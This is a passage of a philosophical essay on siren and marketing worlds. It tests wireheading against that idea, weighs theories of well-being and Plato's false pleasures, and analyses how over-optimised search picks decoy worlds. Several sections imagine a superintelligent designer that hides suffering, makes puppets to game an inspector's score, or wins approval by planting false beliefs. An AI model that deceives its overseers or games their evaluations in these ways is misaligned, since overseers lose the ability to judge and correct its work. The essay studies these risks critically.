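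If we ignore their past, the ten billion people's world fits Sotala's description of one that offends only us. Ruth's world satisfies the values she has now, but it violates the values she herself had at forty. If Sotala is right, her years on the wire may still be better than nothing, and the clearest harm is what the authorities did to put her there. Sotala also thought that a world that makes its own inhabitants suffer should be fairly easy to detect, because we could check it for immense suffering. Armstrong objected that this would be hard, or even impossible, if a superintelligent designer had hidden the suffering. Sotala didn't dispute that, but still thought it would be easier than working out human values and then checking whether a world satisfies them.

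In December 2022 Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, considered the reverse case, a future that looks bad but is good. Some people hope for a future so good that no human could understand why. It would look strange and bad to us at first, and still look bad after careful thought and with the best tools, yet it would be the best world ever. Steiner argues that no such world exists. He thinks a good future is good for reasons that make sense to him, though perhaps only after long reflection or with the help of tools whose logic he can follow. If a future still seems bad after all that, we have probably made a mistake in building it.

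One of several objections from readers was that Steiner seemed far too sure that ethics holds no surprises, when physics is full of them. The reply in the discussion was that physics concerns something outside us that may be too complicated for a human mind, whereas our ethical views change because we live and grow, not because we discover an external ethical truth. Anyone who believes in ethical truths independent of us will think this reply assumes what it was supposed to prove.

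Another reader imagined two groups of people who differ only in a gene with a slight effect on the brain. After reflection, one group thinks that the characters we imagine have moral standing and that human minds need to be altered so they can't create them. The other group thinks that the characters don't matter and that the alteration would be repugnant. Each group would find the other's heaven hellish, but each can explain why it wants what it wants, so neither heaven is quite indescribable. The example shows that a world can be good by one set of informed judgements and terrible by another, and that agreement among people alive now might be an accident of how our brains work.

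A third reader imagined someone who can count apples but can't detect worms, and so prefers two wormy apples to one sound one. Once she learns about worms she reverses her choice, which looks foolish to her earlier self. We could be in the earlier self's position. Steiner can answer that somebody could cut an apple open and show her the worm, so she could come to understand the improvement. A dog at the vet is a harder case. A vaccination is good for the dog because it prevents illness, which the dog would care about, but no explanation will make the dog understand this. A future might likewise serve things we care about through a series of steps too long for us to follow, and to accept it we would have to trust whoever had followed them.

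Let A*(w) be how good a world w would seem to an inspector with all the facts, sound reasoning and as much time as she needed. The dispute is over whether the world's actual value, V(w), can differ from A*(w). Armstrong's argument from the source of our values and Steiner's argument both suggest that it can't. If so, the apparent value A(w) can still be badly wrong, but only because the inspection was imperfect. If there are ethical truths independent of us, V(w) might be low even when A*(w) is high, and an indescribable hellworld is possible. On the hedonist view, V(w) depends on what the inhabitants feel, which the inspector may be unable to detect but can understand once someone tells her.

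The inspector can do little with the possibility that some ethical truths lie beyond all informed judgement. If a world might be terrible for reasons nobody could ever grasp, it might equally be wonderful for such reasons, and she has no evidence favouring either guess. Ruth at fifty may tell the inspector that nobody without an implant can understand how good her life is. If Ruth means that the current feels better than anything the inspector has known, the inspector can understand that reason and weigh it. If Ruth means that the wire is good in some further way that no one could explain even in principle, the inspector should give the claim no weight, because anyone could make the same claim about any future.

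## Testing wireheading against the definition of a siren world

Even if we knew whether Ruth's life on the wire was good, we would still have to ask whether a future full of such lives would be a siren world. Commenters disagreed about this on Armstrong's later post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), which is about processes that settle on a bad result and stay there. One doubted that anyone could simulate a planet in enough detail to seduce an inspector. Another answered that a siren world need not be so elaborate, because stimulating the pleasure centres of brains in vats takes very little computing power.

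One commenter replied that wireheading isn't a siren world because it doesn't look appealing to most people. A siren world looks like what we want from the outside, but something inside it is very wrong. The commenter's example was Genua, a city in Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels, imagined as a place where people smile and sing about their happiness because they will be shot if they stop.

This argument is convincing when the inspector can see the wires. It doesn't settle cases where somebody has hidden them, or where the inspector sees them and likes the idea.

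### Five tests

The definition of a siren world and the definition of a trap together give the inspector five questions to ask about a world *w*:

1. **Attraction.** Does the world appeal to her enough to win her approval? In the notation used earlier, is A(w) high?
2. **Badness.** Is the world bad by the standard in use, so that V(w) is low?
3. **Concealment.** Is the feature that makes it bad missing from what she sees?
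4. **Aim.** Did the designer set out to hide something bad, or did it drop out of sight as a by-product of something else, such as making the world look good?
5. **Exit.** Can the inhabitants leave, and would they still try to?

A siren world is attractive but bad, and its designer deliberately hid the bad feature. If the feature ended up hidden only because the designer was trying to impress, the world is a marketing world. If the world has no designer, the inspector can ask whether a malicious designer would have picked it.

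Whether people can leave a world determines only whether it is a trap. One commenter on the 2015 post expected people to be able to escape a siren world because they would eventually notice that it conflicted with their original values. That is plausible if the world hurts them, but much less so for wireheads, who may no longer care about those values.

A shorter definition in the same discussion, apparently Armstrong's own, is that a siren world "ranks very high" by all the criteria used to find, describe and choose worlds but is "actually nasty". Taken literally, this is too broad because it leaves out concealment. If a cruel inspector approved a state that tortures people in public squares, the world would rank high and be nasty, but nobody would have deceived her. The five tests therefore still require that something be hidden.

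### Five versions of the ten billion

The opening case has five versions. In *open bliss*, the proposal describes the implants on its first page, and the ten billion people feel all the pleasure they report. In *open craving*, the proposal is just as open about the implants, but the current makes people want more of it without giving them any pleasure.

In *disguised bliss*, the inspector sees towns, friendships and people going to work, but all of it is scenery. Behind it, the ten billion people lie wired up and feel real pleasure. *Disguised craving* has the same scenery, but the people behind it feel no pleasure. In *puppets*, the human bodies in the towns walk, talk and laugh under the designer's control, and none of them feels anything.

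The answers to four of the tests depend mainly on how each case is set up:

| Version | Does it attract the inspector? | What can't she see? | Did anyone aim to hide it? | Can the inhabitants leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bliss | Rarely | Nothing important | No | The off switch is within reach, but they may not want to use it |
| Open craving | Rarely | Perhaps the lack of pleasure | No, it is a by-product | The switch is within reach, but the craving keeps them from it |
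| Disguised bliss | Yes | The wires, and the absence of the lives she thinks she is looking at | Yes | As in open bliss |
| Disguised craving | Yes | The same, and the lack of pleasure | Yes | As in open craving |
| Puppets | Yes | That nobody is there | Yes | There is nobody to leave |

In open craving, nobody lies to the inspector. But she sees people eagerly pressing to get the current and may infer that they enjoy it, as many psychologists did when they watched the rats.

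A "yes" in the column about aims means only that the designer wanted to hide something. The designer of a siren world must also have wanted the world to be bad. A kindly hedonist might build the scenery because he knew that inspectors dislike wires and thought they were wrong to. A malicious designer might build the same scenery, so the inspector couldn't tell from studying the towns which of them had built it.

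### How the theories of well-being change the result

The test for badness is the one that depends on what makes a life go well:

| Version | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bliss | Good | Good by the desires people have now, perhaps bad by those they had before | Poor, except for the pleasure |
| Open craving | Worthless, or bad if the craving hurts | Good if every satisfied desire counts, otherwise worthless | Poor in every way |
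| Disguised bliss | Good, so nothing bad is hidden | As in open bliss | Poor, and this is hidden |
| Disguised craving | Worthless or bad, and this is hidden | As in open craving, but hidden | Poor in every way, and this is hidden |
| Puppets | Worthless, and this is hidden | Worthless, and this is hidden | Worthless, and this is hidden |

The theories conflict about open bliss, as they did about the opening case. As in Ruth's case, a desire theorist's answer depends on whether the desires that count are the ones people have now or the ones they had before.

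When craving replaces bliss, the hedonist changes her mind completely, although nothing the inspector can easily see has changed. She finds nothing good or bad in these lives if the craving is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and she considers them worse than nothing if it torments people. The simplest desire theory still counts each satisfied craving as a benefit, as it does for Parfit's drug, but a desire theorist who counts only genuine attraction finds no benefit. The objective-list theorist already thought the world poor, and now it has lost bliss, the only good it had.

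In disguised bliss, the inspector is wrong about nearly everything in the world, but whether the scenery hides anything bad depends on which theory of well-being is correct. If hedonism is true, she is right about the only thing that matters, because the people who look happy to her are happy. The designer has lied to her, which may well be wrong, but he hasn't hidden anything bad. If an objective-list theory is true, she has approved ten billion friendships that don't exist, and the scenery hides what is wrong with the world.

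She might test whether the hidden fact matters by imagining that somebody told her about it. If she would then withdraw her approval, the scenery had contributed to it. But the test shows only that the wires affect A(w). An inspector who finds wires disgusting would withdraw her approval even if the people attached to them had excellent lives.

The desire theorist judges disguised bliss the same way as open bliss because the scenery fools only the inspector. If the machines also fooled the inhabitants, her verdict could change, because people who want real friends and only seem to have them don't get what they want, however happy they are. That world would resemble Nozick's experience machine more than wireheading, and its badness would be hidden from both the inspector and the inhabitants.

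Disguised craving is the version of wireheading closest to a siren world. Suppose the designer chose the craving because it is a torment that people desperately want to end. The inspector sees people going to work and meeting their friends. But a hedonist would object to their suffering, a desire theorist would object that their wish for it to stop is frustrated, and an objective-list theorist would object to both and to the emptiness of their lives.

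The three theories also lead to the same conclusion about the puppets, but for a different reason. Nobody in that world has a life that can go well or badly, so no theory about how lives go implies that anything in it is good or bad. Such a world is hard to call a paradise, but "hideous" doesn't seem right either.

### Harm and shortfall

Nick Bostrom described a world of this sort in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its society has enormous wealth and advanced technology, and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no one in it is conscious. He compared it to a Disneyland with no children. Competition might produce such a society without any malicious designer, as minds handed over more and more of their work to efficient modules until nothing conscious remained. It would look like the most successful society in history to an observer who measured output and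 invention.

Nobody suffers there, so if it is a disaster, it is because something valuable is missing. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) offer a scale that makes it easier to state how this differs from a hell. They give 0 to extinction, meaning that humanity dies out and nothing morally valuable replaces it. They give 1 to a best feasible future, one as good as we could expect if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of the possibilities. They call a future above 0.9 a eutopia and one above 0.5 "mostly great".

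The numbers stand for choices between gambles. A future has a value of 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. Futures worse than extinction have values below zero.

On this scale, a world is harmful overall if V(w) is less than 0, and it falls short if V(w) is between 0 and the value of what people could have had instead. Bostrom's society scores 0. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, it is a form of extinction, even though its infrastructure is very good. The world Armstrong's malicious AI designs scores far below 0.

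Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss something close to open bliss. They imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. If an objective-list theory is right, that future lacks almost everything of value, but if hedonism is right, a civilisation of scholars, artists and friends might be a great waste, because its resources could have supported happiness machines instead. An inspector who chooses by the wrong theory could lose nearly everything of value either way, and the people living in the resulting future might never complain. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people might engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be very satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

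How far open bliss falls short depends on how its good and bad features combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, so one very low factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent world. If five factors each take a random value, their expected average is 0.5, but their expected product is only (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03.

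Suppose the ten billion score 1 for happiness and 1 for freedom from suffering, but 0.05 each for knowledge, friendship and achievement. The average of the five scores is 0.43, not far below "mostly great", but their product is 0.000125, almost zero.

Multiplying the goods seems too harsh. It implies that intense pleasure is worth almost nothing to someone who has no friends and knows very little, so she would lose almost nothing by being unconscious instead. Few objective-list theorists would accept that. They usually count pleasure as a good in its own right, which is a reason to add at least some of the goods together. This simple model also can't represent a hell, only a world that falls short, because a product of positive numbers is never negative.

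A low score can also make a world sound worse than it is. According to a comment in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow. Our own world, even without any pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future. The ten billion in open bliss might likewise have lives that are worth living but much less good than they could have been.

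For a person making a choice, though, a shortfall can be as bad as a harm. Suppose the inspector must pick between a world worth 0.6 and disguised bliss, which is really worth 0.1, and she chooses disguised bliss because of the scenery. She has lost 0.5 by being deceived, although nobody in the world she chose is suffering. She would have lost the same amount by choosing a world worth −0.1 over one worth 0.4. Checking whether the chosen world falls below zero shows whether she has walked into a harmful trap, but not how much she has lost.

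### Why open wireheading seems a bad example of a siren world

A siren world has to hide something, so a world where the wireheading is in plain view doesn't fit the definition. It may still be a terrible idea, but the inspector can see everything she needs to reject it.

Most inspectors would probably reject wireheading. Gómez-Emilsson, who defends a version of it, complains that the idea tends to be a "conversation stopper" and that people use it to reduce hedonism to absurdity. BLTC Research (1999), an organisation that wants to abolish suffering, says readers almost automatically confuse any such proposal with soma, the drug that keeps people docile in *Brave New World*. A designer who wanted to win approval would therefore do better to propose something else.

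Many people in some of the surveys accepted the experience machine, but that doesn't show they would accept the wire, because anyone who described the wire honestly could offer them only a pleasant feeling while they lay in bed.

The designer of open bliss also has a different aim from the designer of a siren world or a marketing world. He looks for the world with the highest P(w), the total pleasure in a world minus the suffering. If hedonism is true, P(w) equals V(w), so he is looking for the best world there is. If hedonism is false, he makes the same sort of mistake as the designer of a marketing world, because he maximizes one quantity and sacrifices whatever conflicts with it. But he maximizes how people feel, which is at least part of what matters to them, and he doesn't care how the world looks.

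These arguments are strong, but whether wireheading is attractive depends on who is judging it. A convinced hedonist would approve open bliss once she had checked that the pleasure was real. If hedonism is false, she has chosen a bad world with a high A(w). It seems more accurate to say that she saw the world's flaws and didn't mind them than that they were hidden from her. She knew that nobody there had any friends. Her mistake was about ethics, so inspecting the world further would not have corrected it.

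This reply works less well if the proposal itself made her a hedonist. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong warns that someone exploring a possible world could become so enamoured of it that she overwrites her own objections, and that values lost this way rarely come back. The comment with the short definition makes the related point that an AI can win approval by giving people false beliefs or by influencing their preferences, and that the two are hard to separate in humans.

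Suppose the proposal comes with a demonstration, and the inspector can feel the current for one minute before she decides. Afterward she may want the ten billion to have the implants, and want one herself, more than she has ever wanted anything. Nobody has hidden the wires or any other fact from her, but the world now attracts her for a reason that may have nothing to do with whether it is good. Open wireheading is most like the siren's song in this case, because it changes the person who judges it.

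### The forged signal

The argument for classing wireheading with siren worlds is that pleasure is normally a rough sign that something good has happened, and the wire produces pleasure without the good thing.

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, illustrates wireheading with a satisfaction counter in an agent's head that is turned up from outside even though the agent has achieved nothing. Tomasik (2014) thinks evolution selects against faking one's own reward signals in this way, presumably because an animal that could fake the reward for eating would stop looking for food.

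A wirehead's brain resembles an inspector. It can't examine her whole life to find out whether it is going well, so it uses how she feels as a summary. The current drives that feeling to its maximum while her life stays the same. A marketing world does the same thing to the inspector's approval. In the comments on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong made a point that fits both cases. A reader had compared marketing worlds to overfitting, in which a learning program matches the noise in its data instead of the pattern. Armstrong thought the real trouble was that the program gets people to approve its choice, when it was supposed to make a good one.

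Wireheading resembles a siren world, but that doesn't establish that the wirehead is badly off. People often fake their bodies' signals without much harm. An artificial sweetener, for example, produces the taste that normally accompanies sugar, and nobody thinks a diet drink is a siren world. If a signal was only a rough guide to what is good for a person, faking it need not harm her.

Hedonists object more fundamentally that other goods are good only because they lead to pleasure. The forgery argument depends on pleasure being like a banknote, which is worthless if forged because its value comes from what backs it. Hedonists think pleasure is more like gold, which is still gold when it is made in a laboratory.

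Even if the current forges a signal, it need not fool anyone. Someone who knows that a fire alarm is being tested can hear it without believing there is a fire. Likewise, the ten billion in open bliss know where their pleasure comes from, so they needn't have any false beliefs about it. But knowing the truth doesn't always remove an appearance. In a familiar optical illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. The current might similarly make everything seem to a wirehead to be going wonderfully, even though she could explain why it seems so. That would be an illusion only if her pleasure presented her life as going well, and didn't just feel nice.

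### Plato's false pleasures

In Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925), Socrates tries to persuade Protarchus that pleasures can be false in the way that beliefs can. Protarchus replies that if a man enjoys something because of a false opinion, the opinion is false, but nobody would call the pleasure itself false.

Socrates answers by comparing the soul to a book. Memory and the senses write sentences in it, and a painter then illustrates them. Some of the pictures are of the future. A man may see a heap of gold coming to him and see himself enjoying it immensely. If the gold never comes, Socrates thinks the man's pleasure in the picture was false. He accepts that anyone who feels pleasure "always really feels pleasure", but says the pleasure may not be based on anything real in the past, present or future.

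This description fits the people in disguised bliss if the machines fool them as well as the inspector. Someone who lies behind the scenery, delighted that an imaginary husband loves her, feels real pleasure about something that isn't true. The description also fits Kagan's deceived businessman. It doesn't fit open bliss, where nobody is being deceived. A woman there knows that she is enjoying a current, and her pleasure doesn't depend on any belief about how things are.

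Plato has Protarchus object that people call pleasures bad because they involve some other great evil, not because they are false. Socrates postpones the question of evil pleasures and goes on to show that false ones exist in another form. But if a mistaken weather forecast cheers someone up on a gloomy morning, her pleasure is false in the sense that Socrates explained, and it has probably done her good. So a critic who shows that the pleasures of wireheading are false still has to explain why that is bad.

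In the other form of false pleasure, the pleasure produces a false belief, which is the reverse of the gold example (Wolfsdorf 2020). The pleasure seems greater than it is, as a nearby object seems larger than a distant one. Proios (2024), in *A Story of Corruption*, takes this to be an error of perception and thinks Plato uses it to explain why people become hedonists. The most intense pleasures look even greater than they are, and people impressed by them conclude that pleasure is what matters in life.

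That describes well what could go wrong in the inspector's one-minute demonstration. If she arrives tired and worried, the current will end her worry just as it begins the pleasure, and she may mistake the whole change for bliss. The man in Tübingen, whose anxiety vanished as he rated his well-being at 10, may have made this mistake. The explanation works less well for the ten billion. After a hundred years of steady pleasure, they have no recent pain to make it seem greater by contrast, although a distant memory of pain might have some effect.

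Scholars disagree about what Plato meant by a false pleasure, and each reading gives a different result for wireheading. Alieva (2022) writes in *False Pleasures in the Philebus* that many interpreters since the mid-twentieth century have read Socrates as anticipating the modern idea of a propositional attitude, a state of mind directed at a claim about the world. On this view, to be pleased is to be pleased *that* something is the case, so a wirehead's pleasure in the electric current is no more false than it was on Feldman's theory.

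Alieva also reviews the critics of this reading and points out its weaknesses. Strohl, in *A Unified Interpretation of the Varieties of False Pleasure in Plato's Philebus*, emphasises one difficulty with the argument itself. It deals with a very particular case, the pleasure of looking forward to something that won't happen, and it is not obvious how Socrates gets from there to a claim about pleasures in general.

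*Plato on Pleasure and Pain* suggests a reading that is much less favourable to wireheading. Plato seems to suppose that the feeling of a pleasure itself represents something. One kind of pleasure in the dialogue is the feeling of a body returning to its natural state, as when a thirsty person drinks. If the feeling represents that return, then the same feeling, produced by a current in a body that isn't recovering from anything, misrepresents the body's state. The wirehead's pleasure would then be a forged signal, false even though all her beliefs were true.

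*Pleasure and Illusion*, a 1992 dissertation, rejects the idea that the false pleasures of anticipation misrepresent anything. It proposes instead that a false pleasure lacks its proper object. The pleasure of being loved, when nobody loves you, would be an example. A critic could then say that something is wrong with the pleasure of eating when there is no food. But a pleasure can lack its object without deceiving anyone, so a critic who takes this view can call wireheading defective but has no reason yet to call it deceptive.

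### Whether a feeling can be false

Modern theories of pleasure differ on the same point. According to some, part of feeling pleasure is that something seems good to you, in the way that a wall can look red. According to others, pleasure is only a feeling, or a quality that many feelings share, and can't be true or false any more than an itch can.

If pleasure is only a feeling, the wire can't fake anything, because it causes the same feeling that food and company do, just in an unusual way. The feeling might still mislead someone who treats it as evidence, as an itch might mislead someone who thinks every itch is an insect, but the mistake would be their own. The woman who knows about the current doesn't make that mistake, so open bliss involves no deception.

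If pleasure represents something as good, the critic has to say what the wirehead's pleasure represents as good. It could be the current, or the experience of it, but hedonists and their critics already disagree about whether that is good. It could also be her whole life, since a person in bliss may feel that everything is going well. That seems false if her life contains nothing except the current.

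But if hedonism is true, the wirehead's pleasure accurately represents her life as going well, because the pleasure itself makes her life go well. To call that pleasure a false signal, the critic must already have shown that a good life requires more than pleasure, which the argument about forged signals was supposed to help show. Someone who already rejects hedonism can use the argument to explain why the wire resembles a trick, but it gives hedonists no new reason to change their minds.

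Armstrong's siren world deceives an inspector who has not yet chosen it. In open bliss, even on the theory least favourable to wireheading, the current deceives only the people who are already wired, and the inspector knows about it. She might reasonably object to a future in which ten billion people live under an illusion, but she would not be under one herself. Open wireheading is therefore not a siren world on any of these theories of pleasure, though it may be a bad future that deceives its inhabitants much as a siren world deceives its inspectors.

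### The Sirens and the Lotus-eaters

Homer's *Odyssey* has separate stories for these two dangers. The Sirens sing to passing sailors. The goddess Circe warns Odysseus that anyone who listens will never go home, and that the Sirens sit in a meadow beside a great heap of bones. Odysseus plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can hear the song without being able to act on it. When he hears it, he signals the crew to untie him, and they tie him tighter.

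The Sirens offer Odysseus knowledge. They claim to know everything that happened at Troy and happens on earth, and they promise that he will leave a wiser man. Armstrong's inspector gives in to a similar temptation, since she thinks she is learning what is good. The danger is easier to see in Homer, where the bones lie in the open. The song works by making the listener stop caring about the bones, as the minute of current might make the inspector stop caring about the wires.

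Earlier in the poem, Odysseus sends three men to find out who lives on a strange coast, and the Lotus-eaters there give them lotus to eat. Homer says the Lotus-eaters meant the men no harm. Those who taste the fruit want only to stay and eat more, and no longer wish to report back or go home. The lotus removes the wish to leave from people who are already there. It doesn't lure ships from a distance, and the men hadn't been looking for it.

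Ruth's story is much closer to that of the lotus-eaters. Nothing lured her to the wire, and the implant took away her wish to finish her book, just as the lotus took away the men's wish to go home. The rope and the wax would not have helped her. They protect a person who still has her own judgement and expects to lose it for a while, and they work because the ship eventually passes out of earshot. Someone who has already eaten the lotus needs help from a person whose judgement is still intact.

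Odysseus drags the three men back to the ship in tears and ties them under the benches. Homer doesn't report whether they thanked him. An objective-list theorist can say that he gave them back their homes, families and purpose. A hedonist can reply that the whole crew died before reaching home, and that the three would probably have had happier lives if he had left them on the beach.

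## Choosing among possible worlds without selecting for appearances

Suppose that instead of considering one proposal at a time, the inspector uses a machine that shows her possible futures at random, and that nobody designed any of them to fool her. Armstrong argues in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that she would be safer choosing any world that seems good enough than looking at as many as she can and choosing the one with the highest apparent value, even though the second strategy seems obviously better.

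His reason is that siren and marketing worlds, though rare, score higher than good worlds on the inspection criteria. If she looks at enough worlds, she will come across one, and if she always picks the highest-scoring world, she will pick it. A decoy, in this section, is a bad world of either kind that outscores every good one.

### What a longer search does

Armstrong illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable, meaning it is good and she would judge it good, and one in 10¹²⁰ is a decoy. He suggests drawing 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds and picking the best. With 10¹⁰² draws, she can expect about 100 acceptable worlds, and the chance of finding none is a negligible e⁻¹⁰⁰. The chance of drawing a decoy is about 10¹⁰² × 10⁻¹²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁸.

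If she draws 10¹²⁰ worlds, a billion billion times as many, she can expect one decoy. The chance of drawing at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent, and if she does, she will choose a terrible world.

A reader called Lumifer suggested taking the first world that passes, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own method. Worlds that pass are either acceptable or decoys, so the chance that the first one is a decoy is 10⁻¹²⁰ / (10⁻¹⁰⁰ + 10⁻¹²⁰), or about 10⁻²⁰, however long the search takes.

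| How she chooses | Worlds she draws | Chance of a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| The best of the sample | 10¹⁰¹ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| The best of the sample | 10¹⁰² | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| The best of the sample | 10¹²⁰ | 63% |
| The best of the sample | 10¹²¹ | More than 99.99% |
| The first that passes | As many as it takes | 10⁻²⁰ |

Sample size matters when choosing the world with the highest score, because a larger sample is more likely to include a decoy, and a single decoy that outscores 10²⁰ acceptable worlds will be chosen. Another commenter didn't see why size should matter, since a large sample has the same proportion of decoys as a small one, but that proportion determines the risk only when choosing at random.

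Taking the first acceptable world is a form of satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the highest-scoring one. In doing so, she gives up the better worlds she might have found. A reader compared her position to that of someone who is paid each time he presses a button that has a one in five million chance of killing him. The comparison suggests that at some point another look isn't worth the risk, because after *n* worlds the chance that the next one will be the best so far is only 1/(*n* + 1), while the chance that it will be a decoy stays the same.

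Armstrong also suggests limiting the search to worlds that real decisions could produce. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices, for example, lead to 2²⁵ possible worlds, or about 33.5 million. A set that small is very unlikely to contain a decoy by chance. Its worlds are also more likely than random ones to be decent, because they depend on choices that people have thought about. He requires that none of the options create an AI that is trying to score well.

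A short list is safe only if nobody with an interest in the result has influenced what is on it, and this is harder to ensure than it sounds. A commenter imagined that one of the 25 decisions is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, which years later builds a powerful machine with its own goals. That machine exists only if the inspector liked the look of the world that contains it, so it has a reason to make its world look good to her.

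### When bad worlds are common

The case for satisficing depends on decoys being much rarer than good worlds. One commenter doubted this, arguing that there may be many more ways to build an almost-right AI than a right one, and that a world run by an almost-right AI might look wonderful to an inspector. Armstrong called this an interesting thought.

If his two figures were swapped, so that decoys were one in 10¹⁰⁰ and acceptable worlds one in 10¹²⁰, the first world that passed would be a decoy with probability 1 − 10⁻²⁰. Far less extreme figures would also be bad. With nine decoys for every acceptable world, she would get a decoy nine times out of ten if she took the first world that passed.

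She can't protect herself by raising her standards. Decoys score higher than anything else, so a stricter standard removes the good worlds first. In Armstrong's original figures, there are 10²⁰ acceptable worlds for every decoy. If she becomes so demanding that only one acceptable world in 10²⁰ still passes, half the worlds that pass are decoys. A reader found it counter-intuitive, "to say the least", that asking for more makes a horrific result more likely.

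Armstrong thought siren worlds were rare because concealment takes a great deal of machinery. This is a decent argument about worlds drawn at random, but it is much weaker for worlds produced by attempts to build a good one, because such attempts tend to fail in similar ways. An inspector who wants to know whether satisficing is safe therefore has to ask where her options come from, which she can't learn from Armstrong's arithmetic.

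### Why the best-looking world might still be the best bet

The figures also assume that the worlds at the top of the scale are bad, and several commenters asked why they should be. One agreed that the world with the highest apparent value A(w) will almost never be the one with the highest actual value V(w). But it doesn't follow that the world with the highest A(w) is any worse than a random acceptable one. If A(w) is the inspector's best estimate of V(w), that world should still be her best choice, even though she can predict that it won't be as good as it looks.

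Armstrong tried to show why the top of the scale is dangerous by imagining a contest between two superintelligent designers. One has a population of happy people and doesn't force them to do anything. The other has human-like puppets and can make them do anything and appear to feel anything, without an observer being able to tell. An inspector will rate both worlds on a scale X, which both designers know. Which designer can get the higher score?

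The puppeteer can always score at least as well as the happy people, because he can copy anything they do and change whatever would lower his score. Real people sleep, sulk and refuse to answer questions. If the inspector marks a world down for any of this, the puppets will score higher.

A reader replied that if free people knew their existence depended on flashing lights, they would put up the lights and do as they liked where no inspector would look. Their world might score as high as the puppets' world while they lived quite well, though the reader accepted that they would be better off without the lights. The puppet example therefore shows that a world with the top score need not be good. To show that such a world probably isn't good, Armstrong needs a reason to think that scoring well uses up what would have made it good.

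Another commenter thought the opposite was more likely, because good things tend to occur together. A society with few abortions would probably also have little poverty and good education, even if nobody had asked for them. Armstrong answered that a machine told only to minimise abortions would produce a world with no conceptions, or with no people. The commenter replied that engineers who maximise a car's speed and efficiency will make it aerodynamic even if they forget to ask for that.

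Both of them have a point. Aerodynamics is a means to speed, so anyone who maximises speed gets good aerodynamics too. Liberty is not obviously a means to making people look happy, which may be easier for a designer who controls everyone's behaviour. Armstrong distinguished saying that some worlds have a lot of both A and B from saying that the world with the most A will have a lot of B. Whether a world keeps the things the inspector forgot to measure depends on whether they help or compete with the things she remembered.

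Three simple models make this more precise. In each, the inspector sees a world's score and wants to know how good that world is.

### Ordinary errors

Suppose first that the values of possible worlds follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The inspector's score is the value plus an error X, so A = V + X. The error follows the same bell curve and has nothing to do with the value. The expected value of a world with score *s* is then

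*s* × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = *s*/2.

A world that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. A higher score always means a higher expected value, so the commenter is right about this case. If she picks the best-looking of 1,000 worlds, she can expect a score of about 4.6 and a value of about 2.3. If she satisfices by picking at random from worlds scoring at least one standard deviation above the average, she can expect a value of only about 1.1, less than half as much.

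She will still be disappointed if she takes the scores at face value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this disappointment in ordinary business decisions. Suppose a firm is considering three projects, all worth 0, and its estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three will average 0.85. With thirty projects, the highest will average about 2. Choosing the highest estimate favours projects that the firm has overrated, and the more projects it considers, the larger the error it should expect.

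The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In 2007 they published a correction explaining that a mistake in their simulation had made most of the figures too low. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the firm picks the best of the three projects 73 per cent of the time, but it should still expect the project's value to fall short of the estimate by 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported.

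Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what we already know about how good such options usually are. In the bell-curve model this halves every score, so the same world stays on top. But the adjustment can change the ranking when the inspector knows some worlds better than others. Suppose one world scores 6, but she has barely looked at it and her error has a variance of 3. Its expected value is 6 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1.5. Another scores only 3, but she has studied it closely and her error has a variance of 0.5. Its expected value is 3 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2, so she should choose the second world.

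*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, says that its author published a paper with a similar hierarchical Bayesian analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, and that other authors cited the paper three times in 20 years. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) tests a version of the method in simulations and at the technology company Meta. It reports that this version reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

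An analyst at Meta can learn from the company's many similar past decisions how large its errors usually are. The inspector can't do this, because nobody has yet chosen a future and seen how it turned out. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* raises a similar problem about charities, arguing that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood, and that expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities is a mistake. If so, the inspector can know that she ought to shrink her scores without knowing by how much.

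### Rare but enormous errors

Huge errors are almost impossible if errors follow a bell curve. But some quantities, such as gains and losses on financial markets, have heavy tails: extreme values occur much more often than they would under a bell curve. If the inspector's errors have heavy tails, high scores stop being informative.

Suppose that value follows the same bell curve, but she overrates every world by at least 1, and the chance that she overrates it by more than *x* is 1/*x*³. A world could score 10 because it is really worth 10, but the chance of that is less than one in 10²³. It could also be an ordinary world that she has overrated by about 10, which happens about once in a thousand draws. Nearly every world that scores 10 is therefore an ordinary one that she has greatly overrated.

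Among worlds that score at least 3, the average value is about 1.3. It falls to about 0.3 among those that score at least 10, and to about 0.03 among those that score at least 100, which is almost the same as for a world chosen at random. So she does best with a moderate standard, much as Armstrong recommends, even if nobody has hidden anything from her. With heavy tails, a very high standard makes her search useless, but the average never falls below that of a random world.

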